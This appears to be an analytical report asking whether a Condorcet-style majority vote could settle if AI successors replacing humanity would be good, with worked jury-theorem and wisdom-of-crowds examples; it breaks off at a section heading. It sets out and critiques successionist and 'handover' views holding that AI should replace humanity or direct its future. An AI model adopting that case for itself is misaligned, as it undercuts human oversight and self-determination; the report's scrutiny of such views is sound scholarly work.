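# Can a majority vote settle whether AI successors would be worth having?

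## The question and the argument for letting a majority decide

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for suitable artificial intelligence to replace humanity. The AI successors could be individual systems or whole populations of them, and the future would belong mainly to them instead of to humanity. Some people who build AI or write about it support this view, but a great many people oppose it. Replacing humanity would be hard to undo and would affect people who have never heard of the debate.

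When a decision affects everybody and the specialists disagree, a vote is a natural suggestion. People mostly defend voting as fair, but some make the bolder claim that majorities tend to be right. Philosophers call arguments based on this claim epistemic democracy ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). Many of these arguments rely on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when a large group of fallible voters will almost certainly pick the correct alternative. If majorities tend to be right, then perhaps a majority vote could settle whether AI successors would be worth having.

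### What successionists claim

Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, writes and broadcasts about what he calls a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* gives his definition: a being that exceeds the whole human race in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" seems to make moral value a consequence of the other three qualities, so that a being that outdid us in ability would for that reason count for more than we do. A critic could grant that AI systems will surpass people in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and deny only that this would give them greater moral value.

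Some versions are conditional. *Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, is an interview with the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, and its full title includes the words "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". A podcast title simplifies, but the "if" matters because, on this version, machines that were clever but not conscious would have no claim on the future.

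The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning from evolution. He argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks future AIs are our descendants even though they have no human DNA, because the general theory of Darwinian selection uses "descendant" for any later thing that an earlier thing causes and that shares its tendencies. Features can be passed on through culture as well as DNA, and Hanson holds that culture has driven most of human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. Even pebbles that someone kicks into other pebbles leave descendants in this sense, though poor ones, because they pass on few features and soon stop rolling. Advanced AIs would be far better descendants, because they are already taking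 in nearly all the human culture they can and could spread widely.

A reader commenting below Hanson's essay objected that people care about their biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and that calling AIs "descendants" does not extend that attachment to them. This seems right. Hanson has shown at most that AIs belong to a class whose other members we tend to favour, which leaves open whether a future that belonged to them would be good.

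Others go further than Faggella or Hanson. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as "an intermediary step. A bootloader, if you will". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system. According to Teslo, Elon Musk first took an interest in AI to fight the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page, but now seems to have come to accept it.

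Émile Torres, like Teslo, is an opponent, and objects even to the label. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term obscures a wider wish, common in Silicon Valley, for posthumans of some kind to replace our species. Many people who share that wish reject AI successionism because they want to become the posthumans themselves, by being enhanced, merged with machines, or uploaded as software. AI successionists would instead build new beings from scratch and let them displace us. Torres opposes both camps and expects ordinary people to die out in either future, since they would be of no use to the posthumans and would go on consuming resources. The distinction between the camps is useful even to someone who doubts that forecast. In this report, "AI successors" means new beings, not altered people.

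### The dispute over handing over control

A related view drew much attention in the autumn of 2026. Teslo uses "handoverist" to mean someone who expects humanity to survive but would let AI direct its future. In her first three weeks in San Francisco, she kept meeting people who thought this way, including an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her that it was not his preferred outcome but he could see no other. She reads the blogger Scott Alexander as favouring a version in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (that its aims are the ones they meant it to have), and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo finds it hard to see where most of humanity would give its consent.

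Two weeks after her essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to her sources, some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, share the belief that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driving, which they say people should do much less once statistics show that autonomous cars are safer. Rival executives objected publicly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who holds it thinks the outcome is good.

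Much of this comes from unnamed sources and competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, flatly denied wanting any such surrender. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security.

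Handover and succession overlap, since in both cases people are no longer in control. But a handoverist may want AI in charge because they think human lives are the most valuable thing there is, while a successionist thinks something else could be worth having in our place.

Altman and Amodei both appeal to the public, and others have explicitly asked for the public's agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a statement on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until most scientists agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and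 one of the first to sign, said that the public should have a much stronger say. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports over 133,000 signatures and notes that some researchers go further, arguing that nobody may develop superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole.

The statement is good evidence that many people think the public should have a say, but it doesn't support the idea that the public would get the answer right. The signatories leave the judgment about safety to scientists and ask the public for "buy-in", which suggests consent. Nothing in the sentence implies that the public would know better than the scientists or find anything they had missed. Public support is also only one of two conditions, so a favourable majority could not lift the prohibition alone. And the statement is about developing superintelligence,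 which someone might support without wanting it to replace anybody.

### What the vote would be about

Suppose that everyone votes yes or no on a single proposition:

> A future in which AI successors replace humanity would be better than one in which they do not.

A majority's answer would be a value verdict, a judgment about which of two futures is better. It would not be a judgment that anyone may bring the better one about. You can believe, for example, that a town would be better with a park where your neighbour's house stands without believing that anyone may knock the house down. "Better" here means better overall, which may differ from better for the person voting.

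The proposition is slightly narrower than successionism, because a successionist who thought replacement acceptable but not an improvement would vote no. Replacement includes both human extinction and a future in which a few people survive at the margins of a world controlled by AI systems. A future in which humanity lives comfortably under AI rule is the handoverists' outcome and would need a separate vote.

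The question is still vague, which could spoil a real vote. If one voter pictures conscious, affectionate, curious beings and another pictures unfeeling machinery that runs factories for no one, they would vote in opposite ways even though they might not disagree about anything. Voters may also picture different human futures for comparison, some splendid and some wretched. A usable ballot would have to describe both futures in some detail and explain how the successors came to succeed humans. The argument for trusting the majority depends on these details, so we will assume the ballot provides them.

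### Three reasons to follow a majority

One argument for accepting the result of a majority vote is that the vote is fair, because everyone gets an equal say regardless of wealth or rank. Rost describes a theory of this kind from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who bases democratic authority on public equality. This means that institutions must treat people as equals, in a way that those people can recognise as equal treatment.

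A different answer is that majority rule gives more people what they want. If sixty members of a club prefer to hold the annual dinner in June and forty prefer July, neither group is mistaken, but choosing June disappoints fewer people.

Another argument is that the majority is likely to be right. On this view, each vote is imprecise evidence about the right answer, and many votes together are more reliable. Rost cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that the collective intelligence of diverse people deliberating together outperforms individual experts, however capable.

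The easiest way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what a losing voter should do. If the vote was a fair procedure, she should accept the result but may keep her opinion. If it was a count of preferences, she should accept that more people wanted something else, but she need not change what she wants. If the vote was evidence, she has some reason to think she was wrong. A fair procedure doesn't necessarily provide evidence, since a coin toss can be perfectly fair and still be worthless as a guide to the truth.

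A vote can also express either what a voter believes or what she wants. Imagine a grandmother who believes that AI successors would lead richer and happier lives than people ever could, but votes no because she wants her grandchildren to have the future. Her vote accurately reflects what she wants, but it is misleading as evidence about whether AI successors would be worth having, because she believes they would be. Anyone who treats a majority as a guide to the truth has to assume that voters answer the question on the ballot rather than say what they would like.

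Fairness and people's preferences may be excellent reasons to hold a referendum about AI, but neither could show that its result was true. Only the claim that majorities are likely to be right bears on whether a vote could settle what AI successors are worth, so the rest of this report is about that claim.

### The argument in six steps

The argument below is a reconstruction that applies general democratic theory to AI successors. None of the people named so far has made it in this form.

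1. The proposition is true or false before anyone votes on it.
2. Voters are better than chance at judging whether it is true.
3. Their errors are independent enough to cancel out.
4. So a large majority is probably right.
5. A majority that is probably right has authority: its verdict binds people or licenses action, even against those who voted the other way.
6. That authority covers replacing people.

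The first three steps are premises, and the fourth follows from them by the jury theorem. The inference needs all three premises. If there is no fact about whether the successor future would be better, no answer can be right, and the vote can only count preferences. If voters do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. And if they all took their opinion from the same misleading source, a million votes may contain hardly more information than a handful.

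Mathematics can't justify the last two steps. Step 5 moves from knowledge to a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowledge guarantees authority. As Rost explains it, superior knowledge does not automatically confer legitimate authority. A nutritionist may know what you should eat and still have no right to decide what you eat. Step 5 therefore needs a separate argument for why being probably right should give a majority power over people who disagree.

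The argument that a majority should decide because it is reliable is nearly the same as the argument for handing control to AI. As Mills describes the latter, once AI has proved better than people at curing disease and averting disaster, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to keep control from it. If reliability is enough to give a majority authority, it is also enough to give a machine authority, and a machine more reliable than the majority would have the stronger claim. So anyone who opposes handover by citing the accuracy of voters has already conceded a great deal to its supporters. Amodei avoids this problem by putting legitimacy and self-determination above efficiency, so his case for democracy cannot rest on its accuracy alone.

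Step 6 raises a question of scope, because most authority has limits. A majority's authority to set the speed limit does not by itself give it authority to end other people's existence, and many people will think that the rights of those who would be replaced rule out deciding the matter by any vote.

At present, the six-step argument probably counts against successionists. Teslo, who sought out strange views in San Francisco and found many, still says that successionism does not seem popular or common. A vote held now would very likely reject the proposition. If the first four steps are sound, successionists should treat that result as strong evidence that they are mistaken.

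A successionist can reply that people are biased towards their own species, which denies step 2, or that one shared instinct pushes them all the same way, which denies step 3. But a successionist who makes either reply cannot later cite a new majority as proof without some reason to think the later voters are better judges than the earlier ones. Later voters might know AI systems well after living among them for decades, but listening to those systems for so long might also have influenced their views.

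Acting on a majority's yes vote requires all six steps of the argument, but acting on a no vote requires very little of step 6, because leaving humanity where it is replaces nobody and governments already stop companies from building some things.

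## The Condorcet jury theorem and the averaging of many guesses

The French philosopher and mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind step 4 of the argument in 1785. According to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), scholars forgot it until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958.

People use the phrase "wisdom of crowds" both for Condorcet's theorem and for the separate fact that the mean of many guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses. The two depend on different properties of the crowd, and a crowd whose average guess is accurate can still vote for the wrong answer.

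### Condorcet's theorem

The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) comes to this:

- There are two alternatives, and exactly one of them is correct.
- An odd number of people, n, vote, and the alternative with more than half of the votes wins. (An odd number rules out ties.)
- Every voter has the same probability, p, of voting for the correct alternative, and p is greater than 1/2. This probability is the voter's competence.
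- The voters are independent, so that learning whether one of them voted correctly tells you nothing about whether another did.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the number of voters grows, and approaches 1. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence, because two people who have never met may have picked up the same mistake from the same newspaper.

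Take three voters who each have a competence of 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, which adds 0.432. So the majority is right with probability 0.648, a little better than any one of them alone. For n voters the formula is

$$P_n = \sum_{h=m}^{n} \binom{n}{h} p^h (1-p)^{n-h}, \qquad m = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

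Here m is the smallest number of votes that makes a majority, and the term in large brackets counts the ways of choosing which h voters are right. The formula gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

| Voters | p = 0.49 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| 101 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.979 |
| 1,001 | 0.263 | 0.737 | above 0.999 |
| 10,001 | 0.023 | 0.977 | above 0.999 |

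If 10,001 voters each independently have a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

Adding voters two at a time, which keeps the total odd, shows why extra voters help. Two new votes can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both new voters vote against it. They are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong result as to spoil a right one, and this ratio is greater than 1 whenever p is greater than 1/2. If p is 0.6 and the group grows from three to five, the new voters correct a wrong majority about 10.4% of the time and spoil a right one about 6.9% of the time, so the majority's accuracy rises from 64.8% to about 68.3%.

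This explains why accuracy keeps rising. The law of large numbers explains why it approaches 1 instead of levelling off lower: as the number of votes grows, the share of correct votes settles near p. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, compare voting to tossing a fair coin, which might well land heads 60 times in 100 tosses but would come much closer to an even split in 1,000. If p is 0.51, we expect the share of correct votes to be one percentage point above half. With 101 voters, luck typically moves the share about five points up or down, which is more than enough to erase that lead. With 10,001 voters, it typically moves the share only half a point, so the share rarely falls below half.

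By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than a single voter when voters are slightly worse than chance. If p is 0.49, a majority of 10,001 voters is right only about 2% of the time, so it would be better to let one voter picked at random decide, who would be right 49% of the time.

Very large electorates need only a tiny advantage over chance. A million voters with p = 0.501 do as well as 10,001 voters with p = 0.51. In a worldwide vote of four billion people, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time with p = 0.50002, and wrong just as often with p = 0.49998. A conclusion this strong should make us doubt the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts them mainly because real votes are correlated.

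If the premises held, a world vote on AI successors would be extremely strong evidence, even though no single voter needed to know much about AI. But nobody could measure voters' competence on this question to five decimal places. Without some other reason to think voters do better than chance, we would know only that the majority was either almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

The result of the vote wouldn't show whether voters are more or less likely than chance to be right. Goodin and Estlund point out that if 60% of voters support a proposition and 40% oppose it, the theorem's logic implies that average competence is either 0.60 or 0.40. Suppose that 80% of a huge electorate votes against the claim that a future with AI successors would be better. Given Condorcet's premises, either the voters' competence is about 0.8 and the claim is false, or their competence is about 0.2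 and the claim is true. Both possibilities fit the count equally well, so a lopsided result is not evidence of competence.

### Unequal voters, longer ballots and weighted votes

Real voters are not equally competent. Grofman and colleagues report a more general theorem, in which the majority's accuracy still tends to 1 if the voters' average competence is greater than 1/2, however unevenly competence is spread among them. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) contains the proof.

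Small groups can be exceptions. If one voter is always right and two others are right 28% of the time, their average competence is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two weak voters often outvote the strong one.

A larger group is also no longer always more reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, which shares its title with the encyclopedia entry, describes a group in which each new member's chance of being right is closer to 1/2 than the last member's. If competence drops quickly enough, the majority's chance of being right falls towards 1/2 as the group grows.

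A popular defence of ignorant electorates relies on the general theorem. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, describes the "miracle of aggregation", in which most voters are guessing but a small group knows the answer. The guesses cancel out and the informed group decides the result. Suppose 200 people in an electorate of 10,001 know whether AI successors would be worth having and everyone else votes at random. Average competence is then 0.51, and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

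This only works if the uninformed voters guess at random. If they lean slightly the wrong way, so that each is right 48% of the time instead of 50%, the majority is right only about 3% of the time, even though the same 200 people still know the answer. People who know little about AI are unlikely to vote at random on a question about replacing humanity, because hopes, fears and films would influence their votes.

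Romaniega Sancho also asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is when we know nothing about the voters. He draws each voter's competence separately from a distribution that averages 1/2, so that it favours neither competence nor incompetence, and proves that the conclusion then fails with probability 1. Although this result covers only one way of modelling ignorance, it shows why anyone who appeals to the theorem has to supply evidence that voters are competent.

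List and Goodin extend the theorem to ballots with more than two options, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. They still assume that exactly one option is correct and that voters are independent. Each voter need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. For example, a ballot might offer three futures: humans stay in charge, humans and AI systems share control, or AI successors replace humanity. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option, and chances of 35% and 25% of choosing the others, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. But by List and Goodin's calculations, the correct option still comes first with probability 0.692 among 101 voters and 0.965 among 1,001.

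Now suppose replacement is the best of the three futures, and the same people vote yes or no on it. If everyone who would have chosen one of the other two futures votes no, each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, and the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong. The same opinions would produce the right answer on the three-way ballot and the wrong answer on the yes-or-no ballot. Whoever designs the ballot can therefore affect whether the theorem helps, regardless of how well the voters judge.

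Another extension gives better judges more votes. For independent voters, the weights that make a correct result most likely are proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). A voter with a competence of 0.9 then gets more than five times the weight of a voter at 0.6, and a voter at 0.5 gets none. Romaniega Sancho considers a group of five with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the two best voters gives the right answer with probability 0.9. An equal vote does slightly worse, at 0.877, because the weaker voters can outvote the stronger ones. A weighted vote does best, at 0.927. The two strong voters decide the result when they agree, and when they disagree the other three break the tie, with the accuracy of 0.648 calculated earlier.

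To weight votes on AI successors, we would need to know who judges such questions well. Grofman and colleagues describe how to estimate people's competence without knowing the right answers, by checking how often each person agrees with the majority over a series of questions. They compare this to marking a true-false exam without an answer key. But the method needs many questions of the same kind, and it would give more weight to the wrong people if the majority is usually wrong. Weighting would also give up the equal say that made a vote seem fair.

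### Galton's ox

The best-known story about the wisdom of crowds involves guesses of a weight rather than a majority vote. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh once butchers had slaughtered and dressed it, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and discarded 13 as defective or illegible, leaving 787. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, an error of less than 1%.

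Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found small errors in these figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, and the middle guess was 1,208. After a correspondent named Hooker asked about the mean, Galton reported that it was 1,197 pounds, but he did not notice that this was exactly the ox's weight.

Galton preferred the middle guess, or median, because it is the figure that majority voting would pick. A majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Suppose the 787 competitors had voted on whether the ox weighed more than 1,200 pounds. The middle guess was 1,208, so at least 394 of them, a majority, thought that it did. They would have voted yes and been wrong, even though the average of all 787 guesses matched the ox's weight exactly.

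These competitors may not have resembled an ordinary electorate. Galton thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that the great majority were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged the weight of cattle for a living. If so, the crowd's success shows how accurate the pooled judgments of experts can be. Nobody has comparable practice at judging AI successors, because nobody has seen them replace a civilisation and checked how it turned out.

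### Why averages do well

The social scientist Scott Page uses an identity to explain how a crowd can do so much better than its members. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, writes it as

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

where θ is the true value, each s is one person's guess, and c is the average guess. In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their guesses. "Diversity" here means only how widely the guesses scatter around their own average. (Page's claim that diverse groups can outperform groups of the ablest problem-solvers is a separate result.)

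For example, three people guess how many marbles are in a jar that holds 18. They say 10, 16 and 22, so the crowd's guess, which is their average, is 16, and its squared error is 2² = 4. The members' squared errors are 64, 4 and 16, which average 28. Their squared distances from the crowd's guess are 36, 0 and 36, which average 24. The crowd's squared error is the difference between these two averages, 28 − 24 = 4.

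The identity holds for any set of guesses. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the crowd's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When we square these sums and average them, the cross-terms disappear because the guesses above the average balance those below it. In Galton's data, the average squared error was about 3,831, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 62 pounds. The average guess was exactly right, so the diversity was also about 3,831.

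Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. This guarantees only that the crowd's average is expected to have no more squared error than the guess of a member picked at random, and it holds even for three people who know nothing about marbles. Adding wild guesses increases diversity, but it usually increases the members' average error too, so a wide range of opinions doesn't show that their average is accurate.

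The guarantee also depends on how we measure error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average still beats a randomly picked guess, in expectation, under any strictly convex measure, which is roughly one where doubling a miss more than doubles the penalty. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects that a fact that depends on this choice can't support a general lesson about deferring to the crowd. The objection is a good one when only an exact answer counts. If two people guess 10 and 20 and the truth is 10, picking one guess at random gives the right answer half the time, but averaging them gives 15, which is wrong.

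The evidence that real crowds are wise is also thinner than Galton's famous ox example suggests. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) notes that much of it consists of anecdotes like his. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) compared several statistical explanations, including Page's, with predictions by expert forecasters and found support for none of them. This result can't refute the identity, which is algebra, but it counts against using the identity to explain why some crowds are accurate and others are not.

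### A bias that everyone shares

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone makes. Suppose the marble jar has a false bottom that makes it look fuller than it is, so that each of the three people guesses 10 more than before: 20, 26 and 32. Their diversity is still 24, but the average guess is now 26 and the crowd's squared error rises from 4 to 64. Asking a thousand more people to look at the same jar would not remove the shared error.

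Page gives a formula that separates these effects. If guessers all have the same bias and are independent, the expected squared error of their average is the square of the bias plus the variance of a single guess divided by n. The variance measures scatter. As the crowd grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, but the bias term stays the same. If the guesses are correlated, the formula has a further term that does not vanish either. With Galton's numbers, the average of 787 independent guesses with no shared bias would typically miss by about 2 pounds. If everyone had overestimated by an extra 50 pounds, the average would have missed by about 50 pounds, whether 787 people guessed or 787 million.

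To use averaging on the question of AI successors, we would have to ask people how much better or worse the successor future would be, perhaps as a number of points above or below zero, instead of having them vote yes or no. If their errors were independent and had no shared bias, the average of a very large number of answers would be almost exactly right. It would also show how much was at stake, which a yes-or-no vote cannot do. But voters would need to mean the same thing by a point, and we have no standard unit for the value of a civilisation. They would also need to have no bias in common, which is doubtful because they would all be human.

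A simple model shows how a shared bias affects both a vote and an average. Suppose the successor future would really be 2 points better, and people's estimates follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each person votes yes if their estimate is above zero. With no shared bias, each voter has about a 58% chance of being right, and the majority in a vote of 10,001 people is practically certain to be right. If fondness for our own species lowers every estimate by 1 point, the average is wrong by a point, but each voter still has about a 54% chance of being right and the majority is still practically certain to be right. If it lowers every estimate by 3 points, each voter's chance falls to about 46%, and the majority is practically certain to be wrong. The same would happen if the successor future were really 2 points worse and enthusiasm for new technology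 raised every estimate by 3 points.

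## Is there a fact about the worth of AI successors for voters to find?

Galton's ox had a weight before anyone guessed it, and the butchers could weigh it afterwards. When we supposed that the successor future would "really" be 2 points better, we treated its value like the ox's weight. Step 1 of the argument is that futures have such values, so the proposition on the ballot is true or false before anyone votes.

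### Why the fact must not depend on the vote

According to List and Goodin, the hallmark of epistemic democracy is the belief that there is a right answer for voters to find. Pure procedural democrats reject this belief. They think an outcome is right because the proper procedure produced it, much as a raffle ticket wins because someone drew it, so no outcome is right before the vote.

The jury theorem is useful only if there is a correct answer independent of the vote. If "the correct answer" just meant "whatever the majority chooses", a majority of 10,001 voters would always be correct, but so would a majority of three people who voted by tossing coins. A voter's competence would be her chance of being on the winning side, and losing would give her no reason to change her mind.

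Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say the fact must not depend on the choice of voters, their discussions or the method of counting. It may still depend on people in other ways. For example, whether a town would enjoy a swimming pool depends entirely on the townspeople, but the answer exists before they vote.

A vote on AI successors could break this condition. Perhaps a replacement that most people had approved would be better than one that somebody forced on them. Suppose that, because of this, the successor future would be 1 point better than the alternative if the majority votes yes and 1 point worse if it votes no. Then the majority would be right whichever way it voted, so its verdict wouldn't be evidence of anything. The ballot can avoid this problem by specifying whether most people had approved the replacement, for example by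 describing one that they had.

### Four views of value judgments

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the proposition has an answer that no vote can change, as long as the ballot describes the two futures precisely enough to compare them. But human and machine civilisations might be good in such different ways that neither is better than the other. The proposition would then be false, but so would its reverse, so a majority that correctly voted no would not have shown that the human future was better.

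Constructivists agree that there are moral facts but think that people make them, for example through the principles that a society comes to share. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that jury theorems can apply to constructed facts if the construction comes before the decision. Similarly, English speakers made the rules of English grammar, but a class of schoolchildren can still vote on whether a sentence is grammatical and get it wrong.

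It is less clear that any society has already constructed an answer about AI successors. Shared principles about cruelty, legacy and human dignity may imply one. But people developed those principles expecting humanity to continue, so the principles may not settle this question. If they don't, voters would be creating the answer as they voted, and their vote could not also be evidence for it. Different societies may also have constructed different answers, in which case a worldwide vote would combine judgments about different facts.

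Subjectivists think that a value judgment is true or false depending on the values of the person who makes it. If Ana says that AI successors would be worth having and Ben says they would not, both may be right, because each is talking about what fits their own values. Either could also be wrong, since people misjudge what they care about. On this view, there is a separate fact for each voter rather than a single fact for a majority to find, and a different kind of jury theorem covers that case.

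Expressivism is the hardest of the four to reconcile with step 1. Expressivists think that a value judgment expresses an attitude, such as approval, instead of describing anything. On the simplest version, someone who calls AI successors worth having is more or less cheering for them, and a cheer is neither true nor false. Voter competence would then have no meaning, because no vote would be correct.

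Some expressivists let us call value judgments "true", and explain this as another way of endorsing them. A voter could then say that the majority is probably right, but what she meant would seem to depend on her own attitudes. If 60% of voters lean towards AI successors, a supporter would put average competence at 0.6 and an opponent would put it at 0.4, and neither would be wrong about any fact. An expressivist might reply that we can still learn from other people how to improve our attitudes. This may be so, but it falls short of what Condorcet's theorem needs, which is that voters are on average more likely than not to be right.

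### The case against a right answer in politics

Some people doubt that political votes have right answers, whatever they think about ethics in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's theorem, dismissed in 1958 the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections. Miller (1994), in *Individual Errors and Collective Performance*, sets out the objection that politics reconciles conflicting preferences and interests, so neither a vote nor a result can be correct or incorrect.

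The political theorist Russell Muirhead has raised a similar doubt about Hélène Landemore's defence of epistemic democracy. He values democracy because its procedures are legitimate rather than because it gets things right. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016) replies that purely procedural accounts of legitimacy fail, and that democracy's legitimacy must depend partly on how well it decides. Even if this reply succeeds, it shows only that some political questions have better and worse answers, and whether AI successors would be worth having might not be one of those questions.

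Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, goes further and argues that voters' choices create value instead of tracking it. He takes up the philosopher Everett Hall's postulate that anything a person freely chooses is good for that reason, and as good as anything else that anyone freely chooses. This is most plausible when the people who choose also live with the result, which most voters on AI successors would not. If the successors' lives were full of suffering, a large yes vote by humans would not make those lives better.

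According to Horn, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that whether a town should build a sports centre or a road depends on what its residents prefer, so counting their preferences is a fairly safe way to decide. Dworkin did not think this about capital punishment. The preferences of living people surely count for something in the question about AI successors, but the quality of the successors' lives makes it more like the question of capital punishment than that of the sports centre.

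Landemore argues, in a passage Horn quotes, that nobody would bother to campaign with reasons if no option were truly better. People on both sides of the debate about AI successors do offer reasons, which shows that they treat the question as having an answer. But they could be mistaken about that, as could friends who argue for hours about whether a film was good.

### Good for whom?

Even if there is a fact for voters to find, that is not enough for a majority vote to settle the question. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, lists two separate assumptions behind jury theorems: that a decision has a single correct answer, and that voters share the aim of reaching it. The second assumption fails if voters mean different things by "worth having".

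Different judgments of the same future could all be correct if they consider different people's interests. If AI successors took over gradually and the last humans died in comfort 150 years from now, a 70-year-old voter might find that future good for her, because she would enjoy the medicine and wealth the machines produced. It might be slightly bad for living humans taken together, since many of them want their families to continue. It might be wonderful or terrible from an impartial view that counts everyone who would ever live, including the successors, both in that future and in the alternative without them.

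Dietrich and Spiekermann suspect that this kind of ambiguity is often a bigger problem in politics than missing facts. In a presidential election, for instance, it is unclear whether voters should judge who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Our ballot uses the phrase "better overall", which is the impartial sense, but a voter could still answer one of the other questions.

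### When voters judge their own interests

Perhaps a vote can still have a correct result when everyone votes on what is good for themselves. Miller answers Black's objection by letting the correct vote differ from person to person. In his model, a voter's true interest is whatever she would prefer if fully informed, and her competence is her chance of voting for it. The correct result is the one that would win if everyone were fully informed.

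Let M be the share of voters whose interests lie with the larger side, and let everyone have the same competence p. That side gets the votes of its own members who judge correctly, plus the votes of opponents who vote against their own interests by mistake. Its expected share is

$$M^* = Mp + (1-M)(1-p), \qquad M^* - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2p-1)\left(M - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

So mistakes shrink the larger side's lead but do not reverse it if p is above 1/2. Suppose AI successors would replace humanity in forty years. The oldest 30% of voters would gain, because they would enjoy the benefits and die before the replacement, and the other 70% would lose. If p is 0.6, the expected no vote is 54%. With 10,001 independent voters, the no side, which serves more people's interests, is practically certain to win.

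Unequal knowledge can change this. If the 30% judge their interests correctly 90% of the time and the 70% only 55% of the time, the no vote drops to 41.5% and the smaller side wins. Miller's condition for the larger group to win is that the ratio between the groups' sizes must be greater than the ratio between their advantages over chance. Here the larger group is about 2.3 times as large, but the smaller group's advantage is eight times as great (0.4 against 0.05).

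Even when the theorem applies, a majority vote finds the option that suits more voters, which may not be the better option. A majority might gain slightly while a minority loses everything. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, imagines a pub whose customers vote separately on which sport to show, whether to charge for entry and whether to allow smoking. Three equal factions each care intensely about one issue and mildly about the others. Each faction is outvoted on the issue it cares about most, and the combined result is so unpopular that nobody comes.

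The result of a vote also depends on who votes. Berndt Rasmussen describes a 2006 referendum in which about 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a congestion tax. Many surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and including those would have produced a majority of about 52.5% against the tax. If the question is whether the tax serves the voters' interests, each result could be correct for its own electorate. An impartial fact about the worth of AI successors would not change with the electorate.

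The future humans who would never exist and the AI successors who would exist in their place have the most at stake in the choice, and neither group can vote. Even if every living voter judged her own interests perfectly, the result would leave out most of what bears on whether a future with successors would be better.

Subjectivists can apply the same theorem to voters' values instead of their interests. This is more promising because values can include concern for future humans and machines. But a majority would then show only which future fits most voters' values. A subjectivist who voted no would have no reason to think she had been wrong about her own values.

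### Some voters answer one question and some another

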